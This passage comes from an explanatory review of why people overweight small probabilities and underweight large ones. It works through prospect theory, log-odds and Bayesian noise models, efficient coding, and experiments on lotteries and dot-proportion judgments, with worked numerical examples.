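# Explanations of inverse-S probability weighting: cognitive, perceptual and neural accounts

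## The inverse-S curve and what an explanation must account for

Probability weighting is people's tendency, when valuing gambles, to treat stated probabilities as if they were higher or lower than they are. Psychologists and economists describe it with a probability weighting function, a curve that shows the weight a person's choices imply for each stated probability. In many experiments the curve has an inverse-S shape. It rises steeply from 0, flattens through the middle of the scale and steepens again just before 1, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. This conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a prize counts in exact proportion to its probability. The distortion helps to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and economists have also used it to account for anomalies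 in financial markets. Explaining why people weigh probabilities this way is a separate and harder problem.

### From a gamble to a decision weight

*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) opens its study of the curve's causes with a ticket that pays $25 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. On average the ticket pays $1.25. An experimenter measures its worth to a particular person by finding their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. If that amount is $3.50, and every dollar is worth as much to them as the last, they value the ticket at 3.50/25, or 0.14, of the prize, which is the decision weight they give to a 5% chance.

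The $3.50 is scaled down from a result in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), where the median certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of $100 was $14. The paper set out the modern form of prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk. It used data from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman inferred certainty equivalents from the students' choices instead of asking them to name a price. Students chose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then between the same gamble and each of seven amounts spaced more closely. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount a student accepted and the highest they refused.

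Converting that sum into a weight requires an assumption about the utility of money, or how much satisfaction each amount brings. If a sure amount c is as good as a chance p of winning x, then u(c) = w(p) × u(x), so w(p) = u(c)/u(x), where u is utility and w is the weight. Tversky and Kahneman modelled utility as a power of the amount and estimated a median exponent of 0.88, so extra dollars matter slightly less as the sum grows. With that exponent, the weight of a 5% chance is 0.18. If utility followed the square root of money, the same $14 would imply a weight of 0.37. The table applies the two milder assumptions to the students' median answers for a $100 prize.

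| Probability of $100 | Median certainty equivalent | Weight if utility is linear | Weight if the exponent is 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 25% | $25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50% | $36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 75% | $52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 95% | $78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Utility alone cannot explain the answers once the prize varies, although some utility curve will always reproduce five answers about a single prize. When Tversky and Kahneman varied the prize, the ratio of certainty equivalent to prize stayed roughly the same. At even odds, the median certainty equivalents were $21 for a $50 prize, $36 for $100 and $76 for $200. Without weighting, a constant ratio requires utility to be a power function, but no single exponent fits the answers at every probability. The exponent would have to be about 1.5 at 5%, 0.7 at 50% and 0.2 at 95%.

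A cleaner argument requires no assumptions about the shape of utility. Tversky and Kahneman cite choices that Drazen Prelec had collected in 1990. Most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Under expected utility, adding a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options should not change that preference. But most people reversed it, preferring a 1% chance of $30,000 together with a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. Within prospect theory, the two choices together imply that going from 1% to 2% adds at least as much weight as going from 33% to 34%, whatever the utilities of the two prizes. In *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, Wu and Gonzalez (1996) made this reasoning systematic by proposing preference conditions that test the curvature directly. They objected that earlier estimates of the curve had to assume a formula for utility, for the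 weights or for both.

### The curve in log odds

Researchers have written down several formulas for the curve. The most useful one for comparing explanations is a straight line on a different scale. The log odds of a probability are Lo(p) = log(p/(1 - p)), which is 0 at one half, negative below it and positive above. The formula is

Lo(w) = γ Lo(p) + (1 - γ) Lo(p0)

where γ is the slope and p0 the crossover point, the probability that passes through undistorted. (Put p = p0 into the right-hand side and it reduces to Lo(p0).) As *Probabilistic Inference*, a modelling study that uses the formula, spells out, a slope of 1 leaves every probability as it was, a slope below 1 gives an inverse-S and a slope above 1 gives the opposite, an S. If the crossover point lies close to 1, a slope below 1 produces a curve that is concave nearly throughout.

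The fit to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 data gives γ = 0.60 and p0 = 0.40. A probability of 0.05 has log odds of -2.94, and multiplying by γ gives -1.77. The log odds of p0 are -0.41, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives -0.16. The sum is -1.93, which converts back to a weight of about 0.13. The same steps turn 0.50 into about 0.46 and 0.95 into about 0.83.

The bend comes entirely from the change of scale. Log odds stretch the ends of the probability range, so the distance from 5% to 10% is more than three times the distance from 30% to 35%. A line that is straight in log odds is therefore steep near 0 and 1 when plotted against ordinary probability. On the fitted curve, raising the chance of winning from 5% to 10% adds about 0.06 to the weight, while raising it from 30% to 35% adds about 0.03. For the $25 ticket, with linear utility, the first improvement is worth about $1.46 and the second about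 $0.78.

The formula describes the curve with two parameters, and Zhang and Maloney (2012) have argued that it holds across many tasks besides gambling. But it doesn't explain why the slope should be 0.60 or why the mind should use log odds at all.

Gonzalez and Wu (1999) estimated the curve separately for each participant and found that the slope and crossover also differ a good deal from person to person. With the crossover fixed at 0.40, a person with a slope of 0.2 would give a 5% chance a weight of 0.29 and a 95% chance a weight of only 0.57, so a nearly certain prize would count about twice as much as a very unlikely one. A person with a slope of 0.8 would give them weights of 0.08 and 0.91. Some of this variation may come from unreliable measurement. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their two sets of answers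 averaged only 0.55. Still, one of the 25 students priced unlikely gains above their average payoff just 16% of the time, compared with 78% for the group as a whole. Some studies find no inverse-S at all, so an explanation has to allow for its absence.

### Fading sensitivity and emotion

Tversky and Kahneman explained the curve by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people notice a change less the further it lies from a natural reference point. For money the reference point is zero gain, so the second hundred dollars matters less than the first. Probability has two reference points, impossibility and certainty. An increase of 0.1 in the chance of winning should therefore matter more from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, than from 0.3 to 0.4. This makes the curve steep at both ends and shallow in between.

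Diminishing sensitivity has support outside gambling. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on judgments of probability, compares proportions with whole numbers, where the step from 10 to 20 feels larger than the step from 1010 to 1020. People discriminate best between whole numbers near zero, their only boundary. Proportions are bounded at both 0 and 1, and people often tell them apart better near those ends than in the middle. Diminishing sensitivity therefore ties the curve to a wider pattern, which is more than the log-odds formula does. But it does not explain why sensitivity fades or determine where the curve crosses the diagonal. Tversky and Kahneman also admitted that behaviour is erratic at the very ends, where people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it completely.

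Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed an emotional explanation instead. If people respond to the feeling that a possible outcome arouses, the mere possibility of an exciting prize should matter a lot and its exact probability should matter little. The curve should therefore bend more sharply for emotional prizes than for plain ones of equal monetary value. Their participants preferred the plain prize when both were certain and the emotional prize when both were unlikely, a reversal that a single weighting function for all outcomes cannot produce.

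This is good evidence that the curve depends on what is at stake, but it explains less well where the curve comes from. The inverse-S also appears with modest sums of money, so an emotional explanation requires that even a hypothetical $100 arouse enough hope and fear to bend the curve. Rottenstreich and Hsee called their approach complementary to the one based on sensitivity.

### A noisy signal and a prior

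Most later accounts begin from cognitive noise, random error in the mind's representation of a quantity. On these accounts, a person who reads "5%" correctly still has only an inexact sense of how large a 5% chance is, and uses that sense to value the gamble. Frydman and Jin explicitly assume that the representation is noisy even when the probability is in plain view, and that people value gambles in direct proportion to the probability they perceive. This departs from prospect theory, which treats the weights as part of how a person evaluates risk, by placing the distortion in the perceived probability instead.

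Noise by itself would only scatter a person's answers. To get a systematic distortion one needs a second ingredient, the prior, which is what the person expects about a probability before seeing it, expressed as a probability distribution. Suppose someone expects most probabilities to lie around one half, and their internal signal on this occasion reads 0.05. The signal could have come from a true 0.05. It could also have come from a somewhat larger probability that noise pushed down, and since larger values are more common in this person's expectations, the second possibility deserves some credit. The best guess is above 0.05. By the same reasoning a signal of 0.95 calls for a guess below 0.95. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining evidence with expectation, fixes the size of the correction. When the noise and the prior are both bell-shaped, the best estimate is a weighted average:

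estimate = λ × signal + (1 - λ) × centre of the prior

The share λ is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. A noisier signal has a smaller share, so the estimate moves further towards the middle. Reasoning this way biases estimates at the ends of the scale but makes errors smaller on average.

So far this looks like just what is wanted, with small probabilities coming out too large and large ones too small. The arithmetic is less kind. Let λ be 0.7 and let the prior centre on one half. On average, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185, and 0.95 becomes 0.815. But 0.10 becomes 0.22 and 0.30 becomes 0.36, and every further five points of probability adds exactly three and a half points to the estimate, at the ends and in the middle alike. The result is a straight line, flatter than the diagonal. Moving the centre of the prior to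 0.40 would shift the crossover point and leave the line straight. The line also runs into trouble at the limits, where it gives an impossible prize a weight of 0.15. (Frydman and Jin leave open whether noise of this sort affects impossibility and certainty at all.)

Before most of these models existed, Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, distinguished two properties of weighting functions. A function is regressive if it lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones, and s-shaped if it is first concave and then convex. Prelec observed that the two properties fit together naturally but that neither implies the other. A constant proportional pull toward the middle makes the function regressive but not s-shaped, so the s-shape needs another cause.

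One candidate is the scale on which the mind averages. If the signal, the noise and the prior are all in log odds, a constant pull towards the prior on that scale gives Lo(w) = λ Lo(p) + (1 - λ) × centre of the prior, which is the descriptive formula again. The slope γ is now λ, the weight given to the signal, and the crossover point is the centre of the prior. With λ = 0.60 and a prior centred on the log odds of 0.40, the typical estimates are again 0.13, 0.46 and 0.83. This result is attractive, but someone still has to show that the mind uses log odds for a reason other than that doing so produces the right curve.

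Other accounts propose different causes. Enke and Graeber (2023) start from cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether their decision is the best one for them. Frydman and Jin describe the result of Enke and Graeber's model as a compressed straight line, which leaves the bend unexplained. The salience theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) attributes the distortion to limited attention, which goes to whichever payoffs stand out, so the weights depend on the prizes as well as the probabilities. In the decision-by-sampling model of Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), people compare a given probability with others drawn from memory.

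Frydman and Jin propose efficient coding, the principle that limited precision goes to the values a person expects to encounter most often. The prior then pulls the estimates and also determines where on the scale the signal is most precise. The curve should therefore be steepest over the probabilities a person is used to, and it should change when those probabilities change. With a fixed log-odds scale and a pull to the middle, the curve would stay steepest at the two ends, whatever probabilities the person was used to.

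## Evidence from lottery experiments

Experimenters can infer decision weights in lottery experiments only from the monetary values people assign to gambles, and many causes could distort those weights in the same way. They have tried to distinguish these causes by varying how hard the probabilities are to understand and which probabilities people have recently seen, and by removing the risk altogether.

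### Noise in log odds

The simplest noise account predicts that when the noise and the prior are both normally distributed in log odds, the slope equals the signal's share of the estimate, t/(t + s). Here s is the variance of the noise and t is the variance of the prior. With s = 1 and t = 1.5, the slope is 0.60, the value that fits Tversky and Kahneman's data. Doubling the noise variance to s = 2 lowers the slope to 0.43.

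The slope depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Setting s = 0.1 and t = 0.15 also gives 0.60, so a person's noise has to be estimated from the scatter of their answers, not from an average curve. In log odds, repeated estimates of one probability would have a standard deviation of 0.60 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. To test the noise account, researchers therefore need to have the same person value the same gamble several times.

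Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, sketched this model but did not test it. They had 20 Columbia students choose between sure amounts and gambles, but every gamble had a 58% chance of winning, so the experiment could not trace a weighting function. Students who chose less consistently tended to be more averse to risk, as expected if the representation of money is noisy.

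Khaw, Li and Woodford varied the probability in a second experiment. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), they also offer a reason for the log-odds scale. People seem to represent many magnitudes on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that 10 and 20 feel as far apart as 100 and 200. If they represent the chances of winning and losing this way and use the difference between them, the result is log p - log(1 - p), the log odds.

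The theory needs a correction when applied to money, because a gamble's expected payoff depends on the average of the probabilities a person thinks possible, which differs slightly from the probability given by converting back the average of their log odds. Under an approximation that Khaw and colleagues use, the correction lowers the slope in the example from 0.60 to about 0.54. If the prior centres on the log odds of a probability of 0.40, the crossover point moves to about 0.42. The curve remains very nearly a straight line in log odds.

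### Bidding for gambles

In the second experiment, 28 Columbia students bid for gambles by moving a slider. The gambles used 11 probabilities from 5% to 95% and five amounts from $5.55 to $22.20, which a student could either win or lose. Each student saw only some of the probabilities and valued every gamble in their set eight times, in random order. At the end, a computer picked one trial and drew a random bid. If the trial had a possible gain and the student had bid more than the computer, the student paid the computer's bid and played the gamble, so it was best to bid one's true value.

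Typical bids for gains were above the expected payoff when the chance of winning was 10% or less, and below it at 30% or more. For losses the pattern reversed. As the prize grew, bids fell relative to the expected payoff, most clearly when winning was unlikely. At 20%, students bid more than the expected payoff for small prizes and less for large ones. This need not conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that the ratio of bids to expected payoff hardly changed with the prize at even odds, because the best purely statistical description of the new bids had no stake effect when the chance of winning was 30% or more.

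To explain these bids, Khaw and colleagues extend the simple case by adding noise to the representation of the payoff and to the choice of a slider position, and by replacing the normal prior with one that is flat over a range of log odds. In this model, representing a payoff precisely takes effort, which is less worthwhile when the payoff is unlikely. The bidder therefore represents the size of an unlikely prize less precisely, and the estimate is pulled towards the typical prize, so that small prizes seem larger than they are and large ones smaller. The bidder is risk-neutral and maximises expected money, given these imprecise representations.

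The table compares several models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises both misfit and extra parameters. A lower score is better, and a difference of 10 corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the better model.

| Model of the bids | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Noise in probability, payoff and response | 3236 |
| Same, without payoff noise | 3242 |
| Same, without response noise | 3317 |
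| Same, without probability noise | 4005 |
| Noise in the computed expected value and the response | 3958 |
| Prospect theory, best-fitting version | 3284 |
| Prospect theory with undistorted probabilities | 3775 |

Removing the noise in probability worsens the model's fit by far the most. Adding an ordinary weighting function to prospect theory improves its fit by nearly 500 points, so most of that loss comes from no longer distorting probability at all, whatever the source of the distortion. The loss is therefore weaker evidence for noise than its size suggests. The noise model fits 47 points better than the best version of prospect theory. This implies odds of more than 17 billion to one in its favor, but the odds compare only these two models, fitted to the average bids of 28 students.

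The poor fit of the model with noise in the computed expected value is more informative. When every gamble has the same prize, a misperceived probability and a misremembered expected value produce the same bids. Khaw and colleagues could tell these two errors apart because they varied probabilities and prizes independently.

Their model also predicts that the curve will depend on how the experimenter asks people to value a gamble. In the model, someone choosing between a gamble and one sure amount also perceives the sure amount imprecisely, and their estimate of it shifts towards the amounts they expect to be offered. A fair sure alternative to a gamble with a 5% chance of winning is small compared with those amounts, so it seems larger than it is and the gamble becomes less attractive. People do overvalue unlikely gains less often in such choices than when they name a price for the gamble.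 Some of the apparent overweighting of small probabilities may therefore come from the pricing task rather than from how people treat probabilities.

### Doubt and difficulty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured noise by asking people about it directly, which is faster than measuring the scatter in repeated answers. In their main lottery experiment, 500 online participants gave certainty equivalents for gambles with prizes of $15 to $25 and chances from 1% to 99%. After each answer, participants said how certain they were, from 0% to 100%, that the gamble's true value to them was within 50 cents of the amount they had given. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that certainty, so someone who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

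Participants expressed some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations. Those who were more uncertain also gave more variable answers when the same gamble was repeated, although the correlation was only 0.27. The more uncertain people were, the flatter their probability weighting. Enke and Graeber's regression predicts that people with no uncertainty would value a 10% chance at about 27% of the prize and a 90% chance at about 85%. At an uncertainty of 50%, the figures would be 36% and 68%.

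This correlation might also have arisen because inattentive participants answered both questions carelessly. Enke and Graeber respond that even among participants who expressed some uncertainty, the weighting flattened steadily as uncertainty rose. This doesn't rule out carelessness, since random clicking produces high uncertainty ratings more often than careful answering does. The correlation of 0.70 between two ratings of the same gamble is better evidence against it, because random clicks are unlikely to produce such a correlation.

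Better evidence comes from making the gambles harder to evaluate. Some participants saw the chance of winning written as an arithmetic expression, such as (7 × 6/2 - 11)% for 10%. In an earlier experiment with 700 people, some gambles were compound lotteries, in which a known chance p was replaced by one drawn at random from within five percentage points of p, leaving the overall chance at p. The arithmetic raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% and the compound lotteries raised it by 23%. In both cases valuations became less sensitive to probability and moved towards the middle, as the noise account predicts. A simple dislike of complicated gambles would have lowered all valuations.

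It is less clear what people's answers move towards. In Enke and Graeber's model, the average answer is λ × (best answer) + (1 - λ) × (default), where the default is the answer a person would give without thinking and λ falls as noise rises. They estimate the default at 40% to 43% of the prize. To try to shift it, they ran further experiments that divided the possible outcomes into ten states instead of two, without changing the payoffs or their chances. If people start by assuming every state is equally likely, their valuations should have fallen, most of all among the uncertain. The results were mixed, so the account still lacks a tested explanation for where the default comes from.

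With a constant λ, this model also produces a straight line. The line can bend only if uncertainty varies with probability, and people were indeed surest about gambles with chances near 0 or 1. Suppose the default is 0.43 and λ is 0.8 at 5%, 0.6 at 25% and 0.55 at 50%. The average answers are then about 0.13, 0.32 and 0.47 of the prize. Each extra percentage point adds nearly 1% of the prize between 5% and 25%, but only about 0.6% between 25% and 50%. Enke and Graeber show with estimated models that this mechanism can produce the inverse-S. The mechanism does not explain why people find probabilities near the ends of the scale easier. Constant noise in log odds would explain this, since the log-odds scale places middling probabilities closer together, making them harder to tell apart.

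### Familiar probabilities

Efficient coding explains differences in precision by what a person is used to. Frydman and Jin build their model in four steps:

1. A person starts with a prior over probabilities. F(p) is the share of the probabilities they expect to meet that are no larger than p.
2. When they see p, n independent units each switch on with chance θ(p) or stay off. The signal is the number that switch on.
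3. The function θ makes the signal as informative about p as possible, given the prior. The solution is θ(p) = sin²(πF(p)/2).
4. The person works out the average p that could have produced the signal and values the gamble in proportion to it.

The formula in the third step implies that, when n is large, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect near p is inversely proportional to the prior density there. If they expect probabilities near one value twice as often as near another, they can distinguish probabilities half as far apart near the first value. Frydman and Jin's prior also combines a stable part, built up over a long time, with a part that follows recent experience. A short experiment can therefore change the curve without erasing the stable part.

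In one experiment, one group of participants saw mostly intermediate probabilities and another saw mostly extreme ones. Both groups then gave certainty equivalents for chances of winning $25. Each additional percentage point adds $0.25 to the expected payoff. In the middle of the scale, it added $0.18 to valuations in the group used to extreme probabilities and $0.30 in the group used to intermediate ones. The weighting function was therefore flatter than the diagonal in the middle for the extreme group, as is usual, but steeper than the diagonal for the intermediate group. The effect of exposure was about as large for small probabilities as for intermediate ones, and weaker for large ones.

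Frydman and Jin also measured what people expected instead of assuming that they had learned from what they were shown. At first, both groups expected intermediate probabilities more than extreme ones, but their expectations diverged within 15 trials. Even within a group, people who expected probabilities in a given range more often valued gambles in ways that were more sensitive to probability in that range.

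The experiment found a steeper slope in people used to a narrow band of middling probabilities, whereas a fixed level of noise would predict a shallower one. These people have a small prior variance t, so under the formula t/(t + s) they should rely more on the prior and respond less to changes in the middle. With s = 1, a drop in t from 1.5 to 0.5 would cut the slope from 0.60 to 0.33. Precision therefore seems to have changed with exposure.

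Whether efficient coding explains the ordinary inverse-S is less clear. It can do so only if people's long-run prior gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, because a uniform prior would make precision equal across the scale. Yet participants arrived expecting intermediate probabilities. They may have been guessing what an experimenter would show them, but the account still needs evidence about which probabilities people meet in daily life. A later test using judgments of proportion has also challenged the account.

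The same result supports Stewart, Chater and Brown's decision-by-sampling model, in which the weight of a probability depends on how many remembered probabilities it exceeds. Suppose the remembered probabilities are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 60%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. A 3% chance exceeds two of these, while 12% and 35% chances both exceed four. The weighting curve is steep where remembered probabilities are dense and flat where they are sparse, so adding middling probabilities to memory makes the middle of the curve steeper. Frydman and Jin count their findings as evidence for both models, noting that Bhui and Gershman (2018) derived this kind of sampling from efficient coding.

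### Valuing gambles without the risk

If the curve comes from difficulty with numbers, it should also appear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this with "mirrors" of lotteries. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, so attitudes to chance can't affect its value. People overvalued mirrors with small fractions and undervalued those with large ones, and the errors were similar in size to those for lotteries. According to Khaw and colleagues, the distortion was larger among people who answered faster, admitted to guessing or made more mistakes on a test of reflective thinking. Vieider (2023) found parallel biases when people chose between two options instead of naming values.

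Banki and colleagues objected that 75% of Oprea's participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Confused people may answer more or less at random, and random answers average near the middle of the scale. Suppose four people in five value a mirror correctly and the fifth picks an amount between $0 and $25 at random. The average valuation is $4.50 for a $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for a $22.50 mirror. These averages look like probability weighting, although most people made no mistake.

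Oprea's reply concerned the choice between means and medians, which determines the result in this example because the medians are exactly $2.50 and $22.50. Using the median limits the influence of a confused minority, which helps show how a typical person values a mirror, but it would also hide real errors that only some people make. The useful comparison is between lotteries and mirrors among people who understood both. If they price mirrors correctly and still overvalue unlikely prizes, risk itself affects their valuations.

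The same difficulty affects Enke and Graeber's data. Among participants who expressed no uncertainty, the median valuation showed almost no probability weighting. Yet in their regression, which follows averages, the slope for these participants is 0.73 instead of 1. Enke and Graeber had screened out about half of prospective participants with comprehension and attention checks, so misunderstood instructions are a less likely explanation here. They also point out that their equation can describe people who think the problem through with probability λ and otherwise choose at random. Average valuations cannot distinguish a person who always moves their answers towards the middle from one who sometimes chooses at random.

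Even if the mirrors result holds, prospect theory could still describe how people choose. Wakker suggested in 2010 that insensitivity to probability reflects cognitive limitations, and Tversky and Kahneman's diminishing sensitivity is not a taste for risk. The result matters more for advice and policy. If people overpay for a 5% chance because they misjudge it, they would presumably want to be corrected, but if they still prefer long shots after careful thought, that preference would deserve respect.

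### Changing the noise, changing the curve

Enke and Graeber varied difficulty, and Frydman and Jin varied recent exposure, so their experiments show that both factors affect the curve. A weighting function that is fixed for each person cannot account for these effects. Other manipulations that plausibly add noise, such as time pressure or a simultaneous memory task, also move choices further from expected value.

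The evidence from reducing the noise is less consistent. Oprea and Vieider (2024) let people watch several draws from a gamble and found that their valuations were closer to the expected payoff. But Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that when people learn the odds only by sampling, they often give rare outcomes too little weight rather than too much. Khaw and colleagues reply that a small sample often contains no rare outcome at all, so the error lies in the information people receive. Enke and Graeber, however, say it is not obvious that their own approach can explain the reversal.

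These manipulations also affect more than one step of a valuation. Writing 10% as an arithmetic sum makes the number harder to read and leaves less attention for combining it with the prize and choosing an amount. Someone who has valued many middling gambles has practised naming middling amounts of money as well as perceiving middling probabilities. Varying the prizes independently, as Khaw and colleagues did, rules out some of these alternatives, but participants still answer with an amount of money. To find out whether the distortion is already present in the perceived probability, researchers need tasks in which people judge a probability or proportion without pricing anything.

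## Evidence from judgments of frequency and proportion

People also misjudge proportions when no money is involved. In a common version of the task, a person briefly sees several hundred black and white dots, then marks on a scale from 0 to 100% what share were black. A bias in the answers cannot come from utility or a dislike of risk, but it can still come from how people use the response scale.

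### One formula, many tasks

Zhang and Maloney (2012) tested whether probability distortion is also linear in log odds outside gambling. They reanalysed 20 datasets from 12 studies, which were all the studies whose data they could recover, according to *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020). In some, people estimated how often each letter occurs in English text or how many people die of various causes. In others, they made judgments about dots, rated their confidence, decided whether a faint signal was present or chose between gambles. A straight line in log odds described the distortion well in every case.

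The results vary across tasks. The crossover point is usually near 0.5 for dots but about 0.37 for gambles. Judgments of letter frequency test only the bottom of the scale, because even the most common letter, e, makes up only about 13% of English text. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated small frequencies of death and underestimated larger ones. People also exaggerated some causes of death and played down others that were equally common, a bias that no single curve can describe.

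Zhang and Maloney also ran three experiments in which the curve changed within a single task. In one dataset, 11 people each made 800 judgments of proportions from 1% to 99%, in displays of 200 to 600 dots. The slope fell as the number of dots rose, and because displays of different sizes came in random order, the same person used different curves from one trial to the next.

A shared formula is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a line with a free slope and a free crossover point can fit many smooth curves, and the errors that produce those curves may have little in common. For example, people estimate letter frequencies from memory, while someone who glimpses a display of dots has probably taken in only some of them. A more informative test is whether people who distort proportions in an unusual way also distort the probabilities in gambles in that way.

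### Curves that bend the other way

Some people give small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much, producing an S-shaped curve (a slope above 1). Zhang and Maloney found such curves in judgments of frequency and confidence. Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) gave the same participants ordinary gambles and a mathematically equivalent task in which the chance of winning depended on their own movements. The gambles produced the usual inverse-S, but an S-shape tended to fit the movement task better. A minority of people also show the S-shape in ordinary tasks, including a few of the 22 participants in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency*, a later study of dot judgments with brain recordings.

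The best-known reversal occurs in decisions from experience, where people learn the odds by sampling and tend to underweight rare outcomes. Samples that miss the rare outcome cannot fully explain this. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) found that people still underweighted rare outcomes when their samples contained them in the right proportion, even though the same people judged the frequencies accurately. Their error must have arisen after they estimated the frequencies, or in a process that did not use those estimates.

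These cases add to the evidence against a curve that is fixed for each person. They are also a problem for the simplest noise account, because its slope, t/(t + s), cannot exceed 1.

### A bounded scale

Zhang and colleagues proposed a bounded log-odds model, in which the slope can change with the task and can exceed 1. It has four steps:

1. Convert the probability p to log odds and clip the result. Anything below a lower bound moves up to that bound, and anything above an upper bound moves down to it.
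2. Stretch or squeeze the interval between the bounds to fill an internal scale running from -Ψ to Ψ, which is equally noisy throughout.
3. Average the internal value with an anchor. The internal value's share is 1/(1 + κp(1 - p)), where κ is a positive constant, so it counts least when p is near one half and uncertainty is greatest.
4. Convert the average from log odds back to a probability.

For gambles, the median bounds on the log odds were -0.60 and 1.75, which correspond to probabilities of 0.35 and 0.85. To illustrate, suppose Ψ is 1.5, κ is 2 and the anchor is 0. For a 5% chance, clipping raises the log odds from -2.94 to -0.60, which maps to -1.5, the bottom of the internal scale. Averaging this value with the anchor, with a share of 0.91 for the internal value, gives -1.37, or a decision weight of 0.20. By the same steps, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.19 and a 25% chance gets 0.25.

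All three chances have the same internal value after clipping, so only the averaging step distinguishes them, and its formula uses the true p. Zhang and colleagues explain that this term approximates a person's rough sense of their own uncertainty, not knowledge of p. The model still needs some information about small probabilities to remain after clipping. It also gives an impossible prize a positive weight, 0.18 in this example.

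The bounds make sense if the internal scale can hold a limited amount of information. A scale that covers a wide range of log odds places neighbouring probabilities close together, making them easy to confuse, while a narrower one separates them better but loses the differences between extreme probabilities. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much information about the true probability each choice of bounds would preserve. The median bounds came within 1.3% of the maximum for dots and 2.8% for gambles. Without clipping, the shortfalls would have been 16.7% and 12.3%.

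A narrower range also means a steeper slope, because the same internal scale covers a smaller span of probabilities. Across 12 earlier studies of gambling, slopes were steeper where the gambles covered a narrower range of log odds, with a rank correlation of -0.56 between range and slope. This agrees with Frydman and Jin's finding that exposure to middling probabilities steepened the middle of the curve.

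The averaging step explains why slopes fell as the dot displays grew. If a person takes in 100 dots at a glance, they sample half of a 200-dot display but only a sixth of a 600-dot display, so the variance of the sampled proportion is about two-thirds higher for the larger display. The person should therefore rely more on the anchor for the larger display, which flattens the curve.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues had 75 people value 165 gambles and judge displays of dots, using the same 11 probabilities in both tasks. They compared 12 models that differed in the scale, whether it was bounded, and how uncertainty affected the averaging. The bounded log-odds model had the best total score in both tasks. The plain log-odds line fitted the average participant almost as well, so the extra steps mattered mainly for explaining individual differences. About 10% of participants had S-shaped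 curves.

Each person did both tasks, so their results can also be checked for a common mechanism. People's slopes in the two tasks were not positively correlated, and their crossover points had a rank correlation of only 0.23. The correlation was higher, at 0.40, for the size of a person's internal scale relative to the noise in their answers. This suggests that a person's precision is limited in the same way in both tasks, but that the curve is not the same. Part of the correlation may reflect care, since a careful participant would answer more consistently in both tasks.

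Zhang and colleagues exclude decisions from experience from their model because a person can average the rewards they have seen without estimating any frequency. The restriction is reasonable, but it means that the best-known reversal of the inverse-S pattern needs another explanation.

### Adding a boundary

Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, attribute the distortion to the fact that probabilities cannot be below 0 or above 1. Someone with a noisy signal near 0 can rule out values below 0, which leaves mostly values higher than the signal and raises the best estimate. If this is the cause, a boundary invented by an experimenter should also push estimates away from it.

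Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, all probabilities seem equally likely beforehand and the signal is 0.50. The best estimate is then 0.50, but it falls to about 0.42 if the person has learned that the probability is at most 0.5, and rises to about 0.58 if they have learned that it is at least 0.5.

Bedi and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments. In two, 71 and 69 people valued lotteries, and in the third, 59 people estimated probabilities in a perceptual task. The instructions sometimes announced a narrower range of probabilities, and more complex fractions added noise. More noise strengthened the usual distortion near 0 and 1 in both kinds of task. With an added boundary at 0.5, answers were lower for probabilities just below it and higher for those just above it, which produced an inverse-S curve in each half of the scale. The added boundary changed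 lottery valuations by about 15%. Boundaries at 0.34 and 0.66 produced three inverse-S curves.

Answers also varied less near the boundaries, and Bedi and colleagues argue that earlier noise models cannot explain why the distortion and the reduced variability occur together. This claim is too strong for the boundaries at 0 and 1, because constant noise in log odds becomes very small there when converted back to probability. A log-odds model therefore also predicts less variable answers near 0 and 1. The invented boundaries are better evidence, because a model with a fixed log-odds scale predicts no change when a boundary is placed at 0.5. However, people can also use an announced range to judge which answers are sensible. If they replaced every answer above 0.5 with 0.5, their answers for proportions just below 0.5 would be lower on average and less variable, even if their perception had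 not changed.

### Precision, boundaries and expectations

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, combine these ideas in one model. As in earlier noise models, a person combines a noisy signal with a prior, but encoding precision and the prior can each take any shape along the scale. When the noise is small, the average error has three parts:

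- Regression from the boundaries pushes estimates inwards from 0 and 1, as in Bedi and colleagues' account. High precision weakens it.
- Repulsion pushes estimates away from values that the mind represents precisely.
- Attraction pulls estimates towards the values a person expects, most strongly where precision is low.

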